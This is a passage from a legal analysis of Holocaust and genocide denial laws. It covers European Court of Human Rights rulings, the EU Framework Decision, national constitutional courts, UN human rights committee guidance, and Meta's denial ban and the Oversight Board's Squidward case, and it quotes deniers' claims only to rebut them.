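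This answers a question that *Faurisson* left open. The man who politely doubts that the gas chambers at Treblinka existed, though archaeologists have found their rubble, would probably lose in Strasbourg if France or Germany had convicted him, because the Court would presume he was hostile even though he never expressed hostility.

Seven judges dissented from the finding of a violation. They considered the Armenian genocide a clearly established fact and read Perinçek's speeches as an insult to a whole people. They also objected that the majority's reliance on geography undermined the universality of human rights, since it could leave people in Europe almost free to deny the genocides in Rwanda and Cambodia. They asked whether the passage of time would make Holocaust denial acceptable in twenty or thirty years. The majority left this possible by calling such denial particularly upsetting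 "at this stage". A ninety-year limit, counted from the earliest mass shootings, would be reached in 2031.

Angelika Nußberger, who voted with the majority, also rejected its distinction. She thought solidarity with the victims of any genocide was reason enough for a law, wherever and whenever the crime took place, provided parliament had debated the matter openly and the law was clear. She faulted the Swiss law for not naming the Armenian genocide, which left the courts to decide what counted as genocide. The laws on Holocaust denial, by contrast, name the Nazi regime or refer to the Nuremberg charter.

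The International Federation for Human Rights, which intervened in the case, warned against a "hierarchy of genocides". It wanted the courts to look for intent to incite hatred in every case, including Holocaust cases, where it said they presumed that intent almost irrebuttably. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, similarly criticises the Court for rarely examining actual harm in Holocaust cases and says its presumption does not hold for other genocides. *Militant Democracy in the ECtHR Case Law on Genocide Denial Bans* argues that the idea of a democracy defending itself against its enemies has no clear normative value in justifying these bans. Where the idea does have such value, according to the article, it limits the bans on denying genocides other than the Holocaust.

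The critics have the stronger argument on geography and time, since neither explains why denial is antisemitic. The Court's own account of the facts supports a sounder distinction. Holocaust deniers typically accuse Jews of inventing their own murder, while Perinçek accused foreign powers of lying. That difference would justify different results without ranking the two genocides. Applying it would also require judges to read what each speaker had said, which the presumption does not require.

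### Pastörs v. Germany and later rulings

Five days after the Perinçek judgment, the Court applied Article 17 to the French comedian Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala, who had brought Faurisson on stage to receive a prize from an actor dressed as a concentration camp prisoner. In January 2019 it rejected a complaint by Richard Williamson, a British bishop fined in Germany. According to Voorhoof (2019), in *European Court of Human Rights*, Williamson denied the Holocaust in an interview for Swedish television that was also published on YouTube. He said that no more than 300,000 Jews died in the camps and none in gas chambers, although about 2.7 million were murdered in the killing centres alone. Sweden had no denial law at the time, but he gave the interview in Germany, and the Court accepted that German law applied.

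Udo Pastörs led the far-right National Democratic Party in the parliament of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, a German state. On 28 January 2010, the day after a Holocaust memorial event that his group did not attend, he spoke in a debate about the sinking of the *Wilhelm Gustloff*, a German military transport ship. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), he referred to "the so-called Holocaust" and accused the democratic parties of imposing propaganda lies and "Auschwitz projections" on the Germans. The ruins at Birkenau and the testimony of the camp's commandant show that these insinuations are false.

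The state parliament lifted Pastörs's immunity, and the German courts gave him a suspended sentence of eight months for defamation and violating the memory of the dead, without relying on section 130(3), the specific denial offence. The regional court examined the whole speech and found most of it lawful, including an attack on a "guilt cult". It held that Pastörs could criticise how Germany remembers the Holocaust, but that he had slipped a denial into that criticism like "poison into a glass of water".

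Pastörs's contempt for the victims favoured using Article 17 to exclude the speech from protection, but speech in parliament normally receives the closest protection. The Strasbourg Court therefore examined the conviction under Article 10 and took Article 17 into account when assessing whether it was necessary. The Court attached fundamental importance to Pastörs having planned the speech and deliberately chosen obscure wording. Given Germany's history and the thorough reasoning of its courts, it considered the sentence proportionate and rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

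This reasoning depends on the speaker's intention, so it would not easily fit a company whose AI model produced a denial by mistake. Article 10 would still apply, and the Court could consider how widely the text spread and whom it hurt.

The European Court of Human Rights decided *Bonnet v. France* (2022) under Article 10 and left open whether Article 17 applied. French courts had convicted the applicant, the far-right essayist Alain Soral, of racial insult and of disputing crimes against humanity after he published a cartoon that mocked the Holocaust with the question "Shoah, where are you?" His insinuation that the genocide could not be found is false, since its sites and records survive across Europe. The Court rejected his complaint because the French courts had given sufficient reasons. The newer cases on the Court's *Article 17* page concern other kinds of speech, such as a Greek church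 official's incitement against homosexuals, and do not change the position on Holocaust denial.

### The EU Framework Decision

Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, an EU measure against racism and xenophobia, sets out what EU members must punish, whereas the Strasbourg court decides what states may punish. According to Pech, only ten of the countries that later made up the 27-member EU had explicit denial laws when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the measure in 2001. The governments took seven years to agree on it. Kučs describes how most central and eastern European members wanted it to cover the crimes of communist regimes too. They obtained only an annexed declaration deploring the crimes of all totalitarian regimes, and several then passed broader national laws.

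Article 1 requires each member state to punish people who intentionally and publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialise certain crimes against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or origin. These crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes as defined in the International Criminal Court's statute, and the crimes defined in the Nuremberg charter, which include the Holocaust. The duty applies only when the speaker acts in a manner likely to incite violence or hatred against the group. A prosecutor need not show that anyone was incited. The maximum sentence must be at least one to three years in prison.

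Member states can narrow the offence by punishing only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is threatening, abusive or insulting. For denial and trivialisation, they may also require that a court has established the crime in a final decision, and they may accept only decisions of international courts. This requirement makes little difference to Holocaust denial because of the Nuremberg judgment, but it can exclude denial of the Armenian genocide.

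States can also go further than the Decision requires. For example, the Decision does not oblige France to punish someone who posts polite doubts about Treblinka unless the post is likely to incite hatred, even though the excavations disprove the claim. France may still punish that person under its own law if the conviction complies with the European Convention.

Two other provisions matter for online publishers. States must be able to hold a company liable when someone in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit, or when poor supervision makes the offence possible. They must also have jurisdiction over offences committed through an information system when either the offender or the system hosting the material is in the country. Prosecutors cannot bring charges under the Decision itself, so the case always depends on national law.

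Governments had until 28 November 2010 to comply, and many were slow. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights still found four groups of countries in Europe:

| What the country's law punished in 2015 | Examples |
|---|---|
| No denial of historical events | Denmark, Finland, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Denial of the Holocaust and Nazi crimes | Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Netherlands, Romania |
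| Denial of Nazi and communist crimes | Czech Republic, Poland |
| Denial of any genocide | Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Switzerland |

The European Commission gained the power to take governments to the EU's Court of Justice over the Decision in December 2014. It opened proceedings against Estonia and Romania in October 2020 and against Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, Poland and Sweden in February 2021, for failing to implement the Decision fully or correctly. The pressure has had some effect. Since July 2024, Swedish law has expressly punished Holocaust denial that is likely to incite hatred or violence.

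### Constitutional rulings in Spain and France

Unlike the Strasbourg court, national constitutional courts can review a denial law in the abstract. Spain's did so in November 2007, in a case against Pedro Varela, a Barcelona bookseller who sold denialist and Nazi literature. The Constitutional Court struck the word "denied" from a criminal code provision that punished spreading ideas that denied or justified genocide. It held that the Spanish constitution protects even people who reject its values, and that a bare denial, however false, only states a conclusion about facts. Parliament, the court said, could not assume that every denial incites hatred. The court upheld the ban on justifying genocide because justification involves a value judgment on the crime. It limited that ban to speech that indirectly incites others to commit genocide or provokes hatred of a group.

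Pech notes that courts in the other countries with denial laws had always upheld them. Even so, the Spanish ruling is easy to reconcile with the Framework Decision, because both depend on incitement. In 2015 Spain made denial a crime again, but only where it promotes a climate of violence, hostility, hatred or discrimination.

The French Constitutional Council has instead distinguished between crimes that a court has judged and crimes that only parliament has recognised. In February 2012, it struck down the law against denying the Armenian genocide on this basis. The Council held that parliament could not itself recognise a crime and then punish people for disputing it.

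The denier Vincent Reynouard used this ruling to challenge the Gayssot Act, arguing that a law protecting only the memory of Nazi crimes breached the principle of equality. In January 2016 the Council rejected his argument because French or international courts had established the Nazi crimes. It added that the crimes had taken place partly on French soil, which resembles the reasoning in *Perinçek*. The Council also regarded denial as inherently racist, an assumption the Spanish court had refused to make.

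A year later the Council struck out a clause that would have punished denying other atrocities, even those no court had judged, where the denial amounted to incitement to violence or hatred. It did so because French law already punished such incitement, and because people could not have known which statements about unjudged events were lawful. The rest of the provision survived, which criminalises denying other genocides and crimes against humanity for which a French or international court has convicted someone. It covers the genocide in Rwanda, whose organisers an international tribunal convicted, but not the Armenian genocide, which no French or international court has tried.

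## United Nations guidance on denial laws since 2007

On 26 January 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 61/255, which condemns "without any reservation any denial of the Holocaust". It did so without a vote, although Iran dissociated itself from the resolution. A few weeks earlier, the Iranian government had hosted a conference in Tehran where Faurisson and other deniers repeated claims that German records and the killers' own testimony disprove. The resolution urges states to reject denial, "either in full or in part", but does not call for punishing it. The MELA Project, which studies memory laws, lists the resolution under remembrance laws and the Genocide Convention's clause on inciting genocide under criminal offences.

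The Human Rights Committee addressed punishment for denial in 2011, in paragraph 49 of *General comment No. 34*. Lawyers still disagree about how far states can prosecute deniers under that paragraph.

### The wording of paragraph 49

In the paragraph's first sentence, the UN Human Rights Committee declares that laws penalising "the expression of opinions about historical facts" are incompatible with the Covenant. In the second, it says that the Covenant does not permit a "general prohibition" of erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. Under the third and last, a state may never restrict the freedom to hold an opinion, and may restrict its expression only as far as Article 19(3) permits or Article 20 requires. Drafts with milder wording still circulate online; the official text is dated 12 September 2011.

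The Committee does not define "penalize", but its comments on defamation in paragraph 47 suggest that the word covers only some ways of making speech unlawful. There it asks states to consider not "penalizing or otherwise rendering unlawful" honest mistakes about public figures, whereas paragraph 49 mentions only penalties. A fine or prison term under France's Article 24 bis is clearly a penalty. An order to pay damages to a survivor whom a denier has called a liar probably is not, though it would still have to pass the three-part test.

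The word "opinions" is harder to interpret. Read narrowly, it covers disagreements among people who accept the facts, such as historians' debate about when in 1941 the Nazi leadership decided to murder all the Jews of Europe, but not flat denial, which is a false statement of fact. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made this distinction in 1994, and paragraph 47 gives it some support, because the Committee there separates verifiable statements from unverifiable ones.

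The footnote to paragraph 49 counts against the narrow reading because it applies the sentence to "so called 'memory-laws'" and cites *Faurisson v. France*. French courts had convicted Faurisson of flatly denying that the gas chambers existed, although Höss's testimony and the ruins at Auschwitz prove that they did. His case would be an odd example if flat denial were not an opinion about historical facts.

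A "general prohibition" presumably bans the claim itself, whoever makes it and whatever its purpose or effect. France's Article 24 bis comes close, since it requires neither incitement nor a racist motive. Germany's section 130(3) works much the same way in practice, despite its public-peace condition. The newer Spanish and Swedish offences are not general in this sense because they require a link to hatred or similar harm.

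The first and third sentences are hard to reconcile. If every law that penalises opinions about history breaches the Covenant, a state has no reason to ask what Article 19(3) permits. The most natural reading is that the first sentence condemns laws that punish an account of history merely for being false. The third then leaves room for laws that require something more, such as incitement or a specific injury to other people's rights.

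### What a state would have to prove

Because Article 19(2) covers even deeply offensive expression, as paragraph 11 of the general comment confirms, a government has to justify punishing a denier.

Paragraphs 33 to 35 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34 require any restriction on expression, such as a denial law, to be the "least intrusive instrument" that could achieve its protective purpose. Parliament must meet this standard when it drafts the law, as must the officials and judges who enforce it, and they must consider the form of the expression and how the speaker spread it. The government must also identify the threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and show its direct connection to what the person said. Under paragraph 36, the Committee does not allow states a margin of appreciation, unlike the European Court of Human Rights.

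If France prosecuted the polite Treblinka doubter, whose claim the excavations disprove, the government would have to tell the Committee whom his post threatened and how, and why a milder measure, such as a correction or a civil claim, would not have been enough. It could not answer by citing the French Constitutional Council's view that denial is inherently racist, because that view is a generalisation about all deniers. The government would have a better case against a politician who told a hostile crowd that local Jews had invented the genocide for money, a lie that the German state's own files refute.

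### How the Committee drafted it

Michael O'Flaherty, an Irish human rights lawyer, was the Committee's rapporteur for the general comment. An apparent early draft was much more cautious about memory laws. It would have required only that states review them and that each restriction be assessed in the specific context of what an individual had expressed. The Committee had judged Faurisson's conviction in the same way.

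UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes First Reading of Draft General Comment* (2010) summarises a debate held that October. O'Flaherty saw a problem in deciding whether to approach memory laws through Article 19 or Article 20. Members said that governments abused such laws and that legislating historical truth was always a problem. One warned that the Committee should be aware it would be taking "a radical position" if memory laws could not affect freedom of expression in any way. The debate also included a reminder that words can mean more than they appear to, which is the usual argument for treating denial as an attack on Jews.

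During the same session, the UN Human Rights Committee examined Hungary, which had made Holocaust denial a crime early in 2010 and then widened the offence to include denial of the crimes of communist regimes. In its *Concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2010), the Committee worried that these laws, as they evolved, could criminalise "a wide range of views" on the country's history after the Second World War, and it asked Hungary to review them. The general comment cites this passage alongside *Faurisson*.

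The footnote therefore cites a warning mainly about post-war history. In the paragraph before that warning, the Committee had expressed concern about rising antisemitism in Hungary and said the Constitutional Court might be reading the offence of incitement too narrowly. The Committee wanted Hungary to enforce its incitement law more firmly and to be more careful with its memory laws.

The general comment attracted about 350 submissions from states, organisations and others. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts General Comment on the Right to Freedom* (2011), three states wanted the paragraph on memory laws deleted, while one state and several non-governmental organisations wanted it strengthened. The UN Human Rights Committee finished the text in July 2011. The table compares it with the Committee's *Draft general comment No. 34* (2010), which dates from the end of the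 first reading.

| | Draft, October 2010 | Adopted text, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the laws | States "must" review them | They "are incompatible" with states' obligations |
| What the laws penalise | "specific views about past events" | "opinions about historical facts" |
| Being wrong | The Covenant does not remove a person's "entitlement to be wrong" | The Covenant does not permit a "general prohibition" of erroneous opinions |
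| The term "memory laws" | In the main text | In the footnote only |
| Authority cited | *Faurisson* | *Faurisson* and the 2010 observations on Hungary |

ISHR's *Human Rights Committee adopts General Comment 34 on freedom of expression*, by a Geneva organisation that follows UN human rights bodies, attributes some of these changes mainly to Germany. Germany found "past events" ambiguous because it might refer to long events such as the Second World War, so the Committee substituted "historical facts". This substitution may not mean much, since the Committee left "past events" in the next sentence. Neither summary of the July meetings explains why the Committee made the most important change, from asking states to review these laws to calling them incompatible with the Covenant.

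### Whether *Faurisson* survives

O'Flaherty argued in a 2012 article that the general comment had in effect overruled *Faurisson*. The drafting supports him. The Committee had declined to judge the Gayssot Act in the abstract in 1996, but in 2011 it condemned a whole class of laws and cited *Faurisson*, the best-known case under that Act. It had also dropped a draft sentence about judging each restriction in context.

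The new rules on evidence support his view even more strongly. Paragraph 35 now requires the government to prove a specific threat, so the French minister's generalisation about denial and antisemitism, which the Committee accepted in 1996, would not be enough.

However, the Committee never said it was overruling *Faurisson*, and elsewhere in the same document it cites the decision as good law, both for the rule that a state may not criminalise holding an opinion and for the principle that restrictions can protect members of a religious community. In paragraph 33 it also relies on *Ross v. Canada* (2000), the case of the transferred teacher, in which it had cited *Faurisson* when accepting that states may restrict speech that strengthens antisemitic feeling.

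The Committee's procedure makes it possible to accept both texts. De Baets (2017) studied 108 Committee cases that raised historical issues in *The United Nations Human Rights Committee's View of the Past*. He notes that no doctrine of precedent expressly binds the Committee and that people cannot use the complaints procedure to challenge a law in the abstract. The Committee could therefore regard the Gayssot Act as too broad and still uphold a particular conviction under it. Evatt and Kretzmer took that position in their separate opinion in *Faurisson*.

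Other UN experts have emphasized different aspects of paragraph 49. Frank La Rue, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, relied on it in a 2012 report to argue that historical events should be open to discussion and that governments should not impose an official version. His successor, David Kaye, addressed Holocaust denial directly in a 2019 report on online hate speech. He thought paragraph 49 called denial laws into question, and concluded that states should not punish or otherwise restrict denial without examining its context and likely effects, including the six factors of the Rabat threshold test.

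Supporters of restrictions argue that denial can still be hatred, which states may restrict under Article 19(3) and must prohibit under Article 20(2) when it amounts to incitement. The UN Office on Genocide Prevention's *Combating Holocaust and Genocide Denial* (2022) takes a moderate form of this view. It says that "the most serious cases" can constitute incitement, which implies that less serious cases do not. *Freedom of Opinion and Freedom of Expression* (2012), a legal commentary on the general comment, finds a "right to be wrong" in paragraph 49 but also stresses the duty to prohibit incitement, provided the law defines the crime narrowly.

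O'Flaherty is probably right about the reasoning in *Faurisson* and about laws that punish denial alone. But the Committee could still decide against Faurisson today. France would need to justify the conviction by pointing to his accusation that the gas chambers were a "dishonest fabrication", which Höss's testimony refutes, and to the effect of that accusation on French Jews. A conviction for merely contradicting the Nuremberg judgment would be much harder to defend.

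### General Recommendation 35 and the racism convention

A second UN committee, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), monitors the 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. In General Recommendation 35 (2013), it advised states on racist hate speech, drawing on its own practice and on the role such speech has played in the lead-up to genocide. The committee tried to draw the line on denial laws in a single paragraph of that document.

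Article 4(a) of the convention is broader than Article 20 of the Covenant. It requires states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", as well as incitement to racial discrimination and violence. Read literally, the first offence does not require incitement. A government could argue that Holocaust denial is an idea based on hatred because it accuses Jews of inventing a crime that German documents prove. The convention would then oblige every member state to punish it.

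CERD did not adopt that argument. In paragraph 14 it recommends that states punish public denials of genocide and crimes against humanity, and attempts to justify them, provided they "clearly constitute incitement to racial violence or hatred". It adds, borrowing the Human Rights Committee's phrase, that states should not prohibit or punish the expression of opinions about historical facts. "Prohibit" is wider than the Human Rights Committee's "penalize" and could also cover civil bans.

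CERD's condition is also stricter than the EU Framework Decision's "likely to incite", so a statement whose effect is doubtful might meet the EU's standard but not CERD's.

The convention requires states to carry out Article 4 with "due regard" to freedom of expression. In its recommendation, CERD asks them to reserve criminal charges for serious cases and to consider the climate in the country, the speaker's position, and the reach and aims of the speech. Like a general comment, the recommendation is an expert interpretation that does not bind states by itself. The United States has entered a reservation to the convention, refusing any duty to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

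### The Rabat threshold test

The Covenant does not define "incitement", and the Human Rights Committee did not define it in its 2011 general comment. An apparent early draft had included a definition, which required speech likely to trigger imminent discrimination, hostility or violence. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had meanwhile begun a series of regional workshops on incitement, which ended with a meeting of experts in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012. The experts' Rabat Plan of Action proposes six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to punish as a crime under Article 20(2).

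Applied to Faurisson's 1990 interview, they give a mixed result:

| Factor | What a court should ask | Faurisson's interview |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Did social and political conditions at the time make incitement more likely? | It appeared four months after the desecration at Carpentras, while the far right was gaining support. |
| Speaker | What standing did the speaker have with the audience? | He was a literature professor who presented himself as a researcher. |
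| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite the audience against the group? | He claimed a freedom to doubt, but implied that Jews had invented the gas chambers, which Höss's testimony and the ruins disprove. |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative was the speech, and what arguments and style did it use? | He accused others of fabrication but did not call for any action. |
| Extent | How public and frequent was it, how far did it spread, and could the audience act on it? | He gave one interview to a monthly magazine. |
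| Likelihood | Was there a reasonable probability of fairly direct harm to the group? | The Committee cited a general link between denial and antisemitism, not evidence about this interview. |

Proving likelihood is the main obstacle to convicting Faurisson of incitement. The Rabat experts ask for a reasonable probability that the speech will lead to action against the targeted group. A prosecutor need not show that anyone attacked Jews after reading the magazine, because incitement is a crime even if nobody acts on it. The Committee had asked only whether his words could raise or strengthen antisemitic feeling, which is a much lower standard.

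Under the test, a party leader who repeats the same lie every week to a violent crowd outside a synagogue would easily count as an inciter. The test works less well for the polite, pseudo-scholarly denial that worried Evatt and Kretzmer, because its effects may build up over years without any single article causing measurable harm. A court can consider a campaign of such articles under the context and extent factors, but the likelihood factor still requires a fairly direct connection to harm.

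Intent is the hardest part of the Rabat test to apply to AI. The Rabat experts say that negligence and recklessness are not enough, because "advocacy" and "incitement" involve more than circulating material. If a company's model answers a student's question with the claim that Treblinka was only a transit camp, which transport records disprove, the company may have been careless in training or testing the model, but that alone would not make it guilty of incitement under the test. A user who requests a denialist essay and posts it to stir up hatred is closer to the speaker the experts had in mind.

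The Plan of Action distinguishes three kinds of speech: speech that is a crime, speech that isn't criminal but may justify a civil claim or an administrative sanction, and speech that calls for no legal sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect. The Treblinka doubter's statements would probably belong in the last group. The Plan is a set of expert recommendations, and no treaty requires national courts to use it.

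### The Human Rights Committee after 2011

The UN Human Rights Committee reviewed Hungary again in March 2018. Its *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of Hungary* (2018) criticised the prevalence of antisemitic stereotypes and the conspiracy theories that senior officials had encouraged about George Soros, the Jewish financier and philanthropist. The Committee also recorded allegations that the police often failed to investigate credible reports of hate crimes and criminal hate speech. It told Hungary to reaffirm publicly that the law prohibits incitement and to improve investigations and prosecutions, and recommended public campaigns to promote tolerance.

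Those paragraphs on hate speech do not mention the denial offence. In them, the Committee followed up on its 2010 advice on incitement and did not suggest that punishing false accounts of history would help. The omission does not show that the Committee had come to accept Hungary's law, to which it had earlier objected.

The Committee has also considered how far a state must go in punishing incitement. In *Rabbae v. the Netherlands* (2016), three Dutch residents of Moroccan descent complained about the acquittal of the politician Geert Wilders, whom prosecutors had charged over statements about Muslims and immigrants. The Committee accepted that Article 20(2) protects people from hatred and discrimination, but found no violation because the Netherlands had a law against incitement and had tried Wilders, and the Covenant did not guarantee a conviction. If a court acquits a denier after a proper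 trial for incitement, his opponents would therefore have difficulty showing that the state had breached Article 20.

The UN Human Rights Committee explains in paragraph 52 of the general comment that the forms of expression described in Article 20 are the only ones states are obliged to prohibit. A country such as the United Kingdom, which has an incitement law, therefore does not breach the Covenant merely by having no offence of Holocaust denial.

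### The 2022 resolution and social media companies

The General Assembly adopted resolution 76/250 on 20 January 2022, the eightieth anniversary of the Wannsee Conference. Israel proposed it with Germany's support, and Iran again dissociated itself. The 2007 resolution was a short condemnation of denial addressed to states. The 2022 resolution also covers distortion, and it urges both governments and social media companies to take "active measures" and to make such content easier to report.

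Neither resolution is binding, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, with few exceptions such as the UN's budget. The International Court of Justice has said that Assembly resolutions can sometimes help to show that a rule of customary law exists, depending on their content and on how states adopted them. The near-unanimous support for these two resolutions is good evidence that governments condemn denial, but not that they believe international law requires them to punish it, because neither text contains such a requirement and many of the governments that supported them have no denial law.

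The Assembly has even less authority over companies, which are not members of the UN. A company can cite resolution 76/250 as a reason to act, but the resolution does not specify which active measures to take. Deleting posts, labelling them and directing readers to a Holocaust museum would all qualify. The resolution also does not explain how to combine such measures with paragraph 49, which the Human Rights Committee wrote for states with criminal courts.

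The resolution does not name AI developers, and the Assembly adopted it ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its reference to denial spread through information and communications technologies is broad enough to cover model-written text, but the Assembly addressed its request for action to social media companies. Meta, the largest of them, had already banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, when it was called Facebook. Its Oversight Board later had to decide whether a private ban was compatible with the Committee's objection to general prohibitions.

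## Meta's ban on denial and the Oversight Board's ruling, since 2018

Until October 2020, Facebook's rules did not ban Holocaust denial as such. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, defended this policy in a July 2018 interview with Kara Swisher of the news site Recode. The Forward reports that he gave two grounds for removing a post, that it would result in "real physical harm" or that it attacked individuals. When Swisher objected that some of what he called debate concerned simple facts, such as the Sandy Hook school shooting, he himself brought up the Holocaust as an example.

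Zuckerberg, who is Jewish, said he found denial deeply offensive but would leave it up because people get things wrong. "I don't think that they're intentionally getting it wrong," he said. Swisher interjected that Holocaust deniers might be (New Statesman, 2018), and Zuckerberg answered that it is hard to understand people's intent. Fortune (2018) reports that he clarified his comments the same day, and Fox News quotes him as saying the best way to fight offensive speech was "with good speech".

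He had a point about intent, since some people repeat denial out of ignorance. But doubt about a person's intent is a better reason not to punish them than to keep publishing what they wrote. Facebook could have labelled or removed a false post without accusing its author of lying.

### Kaye's conditions for stricter rules

Zuckerberg did not derive his two grounds from human rights law, although David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, had urged companies to use it three months earlier. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, Kaye (2018) quoted Zuckerberg's hope for a process that would reflect "the values of the community in different places", and replied that human rights law already offered one. He thought national laws were unsuitable for a company that wants common rules for users worldwide.

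Kaye explained that companies usually hide an illegal post only in the country where it is illegal, but usually remove a post that breaks their own rules everywhere. If Facebook followed only national law, it would hide a denier's post in France and leave it visible in the United States. A ban in its content policy removes it in both countries.

Kaye wanted companies to apply the three-part test to their own rules, but he accepted that they might go further than states. The scale of online hatred could lead a company to restrict hateful speech that had no clear link to the harms listed in Article 20. He wrote that the company should then state its grounds and show that removing posts or suspending accounts was necessary and proportionate.

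Kaye developed this a year later in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2019), which asked any company whose rules differ from international standards to give "a reasoned explanation of the policy difference in advance". His example was a ban on a racial slur that, on its own, a state could not prohibit. He also wanted companies to consider the six Rabat factors, though not in the way a criminal court would.

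On necessity, Kaye pointed out that companies have more tools than governments, such as promoting a reply or stopping an author from earning money. He adopted three steps from Evelyn Aswad, an American law professor who joined Meta's Oversight Board in 2020. A company should first consider what it can do without interfering with speech, then find the measure that interferes least, and finally show that its chosen measure works.

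These conditions are demanding. According to Lawfare, the American law professor Nadine Strossen favours basing platform rules on human rights law because it protects far more speech than most companies do. Kaye has doubts about denial laws, so a company that followed him would have to explain why it needed to ban denial.

### From misinformation to hate speech

In *Removing Holocaust Denial Content*, Bickert (2020), Facebook's head of content policy, announced on 12 October 2020 that the company would prohibit "any content that denies or distorts the Holocaust". She cited the worldwide rise in antisemitism and widespread ignorance about the Holocaust. In a survey of American adults under 40, almost a quarter said they thought the Holocaust was a myth or exaggerated, or were not sure. German records and the killers' testimony show that it happened and has not been exaggerated. Zuckerberg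 said his thinking had "evolved" as he saw data on rising antisemitic violence, according to The Verge Today (2020).

The ban also changed how Facebook classified denial. ADL's *Comment to the Meta Oversight Board Regarding Holocaust Denial and Distortion Content* (2023), from an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes this as a move from misinformation to hate speech. Unlike the false claim that the Moon landings were faked, Holocaust denial accuses an ethnic or religious group of inventing its own murder. Under the new rule, Facebook removed Holocaust denial because it regarded such content as an attack on Jews.

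Bickert's announcement contains no human rights analysis, although Kaye had noted in 2019 that Facebook was promising to "look to international human rights standards". Bickert does not say whether the ban is stricter than those standards, or why a label would not be enough. The survey on ignorance about the Holocaust supports education at least as well as removal. Facebook did plan to direct people who searched for the Holocaust to reliable information, but in addition to the ban.

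The company has since reworded the rule at least twice:

| Date | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 October 2020 | No mention of denial; a ban on "mocking the concept, events or victims of hate crimes" | Facebook removed denial only if the post broke another rule |
| 12 October 2020 | "Denying or distorting information about the Holocaust" | Named denial and distortion among the most serious hate speech |
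| 23 November 2022 | "Holocaust denial", as an example of stereotypes "linked to intimidation, exclusion, or violence" | Dropped the word "distortion" |
| By March 2026 | "Holocaust denial", as an example of stereotypes "historically linked to intimidation or violence" | Dropped the word "exclusion" |

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still had the word "exclusion" in the rule in December 2024. By March 2026, it had removed that word from the rule in its *Hateful Conduct* policy, along with the phrase "on the basis of a protected characteristic" in the same line. The policy still names Holocaust denial, so neither deletion obviously permits it.

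Dropping "distortion" could matter more. *Holocaust Denial Post*, Meta's page on the Oversight Board case, describes denial as including content that "denies, calls into doubt, or minimizes" the Holocaust, the number of victims or the means of killing. This definition covers much of what the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance calls distortion, including Bishop Williamson's claim of 300,000 dead, which the records of the killing centres disprove. It does not clearly cover excuses for collaborators. The advertisement praising Pétain in the *Lehideux* case left out Vichy's part in the deportations without disputing that they took place. The 2020 wording could have covered the advertisement, but the 2022 wording probably does not.

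The phrase "calls into doubt" is about as broad as the French verb *contester*. Meta could remove a Facebook post that politely doubted the existence of gas chambers at Treblinka without finding any hostility to Jews in it. The post would still be wrong, because archaeologists have found the rubble of the gas chambers.

### The Squidward post

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on users' content. The Hill's *Meta urged to better track enforcement of Holocaust denial content* describes the Board as independent of the company but funded through a company grant. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations.

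Case 2023-022-IG-UA concerned an Instagram post of 8 September 2020, five weeks before the ban. It showed Squidward, a character from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes three claims, all of them false:

- Population figures from before and after the war supposedly showed that six million Jews could not have died. Historians' population data show the opposite, and German documents independently support the total.
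- The chimneys at Auschwitz supposedly dated from after the war. Museum staff did rebuild the chimney of one crematorium, but the Germans had burned bodies in that building, and the ruins of four larger crematoria remain at Birkenau.
- Wartime leaders supposedly did not acknowledge the Holocaust in their memoirs. Winston Churchill's memoirs include a letter of July 1944 in which he called the persecution of the Jews probably the greatest crime in history.

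The user had about 10,000 followers, and Meta did not consider them a public figure. The post received fewer than 500 views and fewer than 100 likes. When other users criticised it, the author replied that the claims were "real history".

Users reported the post six times for hate speech, four times before the ban and twice after it. Automated systems handled four of the reports, either judging the post acceptable or closing the report under a policy from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic that reduced the number of cases sent to human reviewers. Human reviewers examined the other two, on 7 October 2020 and 25 May 2023, and left the post up both times.

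According to Meta, the first reviewer was right because the ban did not yet exist, but the second was wrong. The reason for the second reviewer's mistake is unknown because Meta does not ask its ordinary reviewers to record why they leave a post up. The person who reported the post in May 2023 appealed, but Meta's system automatically closed the appeal, more than three years after the pandemic began. That person then went to the Board, calling the post "neonazi" and pointing out that it was illegal in Germany.

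Meta removed the post in August 2023, after the Board selected the case. It did not give the account a strike, a mark that can lead to suspension, because the post was more than 90 days old. The Board still reviewed the case to examine both the ban and Meta's enforcement of it. On 23 January 2024, it overturned Meta's original decision to leave the post up.

### What the Board decided about the rule

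The author told the Board he or she was an "LGBT comedian" who parodied the far right. Meta allows satire, but the Board found none of satire's usual exaggeration in the meme, which repeated deniers' arguments in a form that deniers often use. The comment about "real history" also counted against this explanation. The Board's conclusion is sound, because a reader who saw only the post would have had no reason to think its author disagreed with it.

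The Board also thought that Facebook should have removed the post before October 2020, because presenting denial through a cartoon mocked the victims of a hate crime. Meta told the Board that the post broke no other rule. The Board's reading fits a list of "fun facts", but the Board also claimed that the older rule against such mockery covered most Holocaust denial. This claim is harder to accept, because a denier who writes in the style of an academic article does not openly mock anyone.

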